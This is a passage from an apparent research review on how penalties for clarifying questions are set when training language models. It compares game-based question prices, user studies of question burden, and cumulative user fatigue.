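During training with effort-based penalties on the programming tasks, the average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 1.2, mostly because the model asked more low-effort ones. A version trained without these penalties asked more and more medium- and high-effort questions. A penalty based on effort can therefore allow more questions, whereas a flat penalty discourages easy and hard ones equally.

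Thirty-three people with programming experience then tried three models on 100 programming tasks, for $5 per task. They said the trained model asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions, and gave it an average overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training. However, it also asked more high-effort questions than the other two models, and some participants complained of excessive or generic questions. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between the simulated user's estimates of effort and what real users found difficult.

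None of the game experiments in the earlier sections included a test like this. When Auzina and colleagues moved their game-trained models to other tasks, simulated users also answered the questions there. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) describes a more recent model that learned what to ask from the consequences of its questions, but all its results about users also come from a simulated customer. Nobody seems to have trained a model on a guessing game that penalized each question and then measured whether people found the model less tiring.

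### Game prices and user burden compared

To compare prices across experiments, it helps to express each as a share of the reward for success.

| Setting | Price of one question, as a share of the reward for success |
|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, diseases | 0.001 or 0.005 |
| Dong and colleagues, animals | 0.01 or 0.05 |
| Entity-Deduction Arena, after the fifth turn | 0.02 |
| Auzina and colleagues, Twenty Questions | 0.025 |
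| Standard formula for telephone systems | 0.05 |
| Hartmann and colleagues, Twenty Questions | 0.20 |
| Zhang and colleagues, break-even price in customer service | about 0.03 |

The last figure is higher than 0.02 because an average question takes about one and a half units of attention. The figure falls in the middle of the range of penalties used in the games, but this doesn't validate those penalties, because the figure depends on how useful the questions were and the designers chose the penalties themselves.

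The time people take to answer gives another rough check. If a person's time is worth $18 an hour, an answer that takes 7.1 seconds costs about 3.6 cents. A penalty of 0.02 per question would then be right if success were worth about $1.80. That value might suit a search for an inexpensive product, but it is far too low for a medical diagnosis. If annoyance were also counted, the same penalty would imply that success was worth somewhat more.

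Success is also harder to define outside a game. Zhou and colleagues compared participants' judgments with the benchmark's automatic check. Participants considered 33% of the conversations that passed the check to be failures or only partial successes, and 71% of those that failed it to be successful. A question penalty that looks small relative to the automatic reward might therefore look quite different relative to what the user wanted.

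A game normally applies the same question penalty for every answerer, but people vary widely in how many questions they will accept. Some of the simulated users in Sun and colleagues' training wanted no questions at all, and others accepted them only at the beginning. Training with a single penalty doesn't reward a model for learning these differences. The model would need to be given the penalty or the user's preference during training, as the models that adapted to changing limits were given the limit.

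Questions also differ in how hard they are to answer. Participants in Zou and colleagues' study took an average of 10.8 seconds to answer "not sure" and 6.6 seconds to answer correctly. An answer that requires searching through code could take many minutes. The most informative question may be one the person can't answer, so a reward for information gain could increase the burden on users unless it accounts for difficulty.

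A constant turn penalty is accurate only if the twentieth question annoys users as much as the first. Users were more fatigued in the longer product searches, which suggests that annoyance builds up, although those searches also included more irrelevant questions. If it does build up, a discount is a poor model of it, because it deducts less for each later question. *Ask or Answer* used a penalty that rises with each question in its health conversations, which matches growing fatigue better, but nobody has fitted such a curve to people's reactions.

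Avoidable questions are rarer in a guessing game than in an assistant's work, because only the answerer knows the secret. The asker can avoid a question only by remembering earlier answers and reasoning correctly from them, while an assistant can often look up the information as well. Auzina and colleagues' extra penalty for repeated questions is the closest the games come to penalizing avoidable ones.

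Whether a question is worth asking also depends on the harm a wrong guess would do. In many of these games, a wrong guess loses one turn. With a real assistant, the user may have to find the mistake and fix it. Sun and colleagues account for this in their evaluation by counting a session as high-effort if the model gives a wrong solution to a vague request without having asked anything. Suppose a wrong booking takes an hour to correct and one question reduces its probability from 10% to 5%. The question takes the user about seven seconds to answer and saves three minutes on average.
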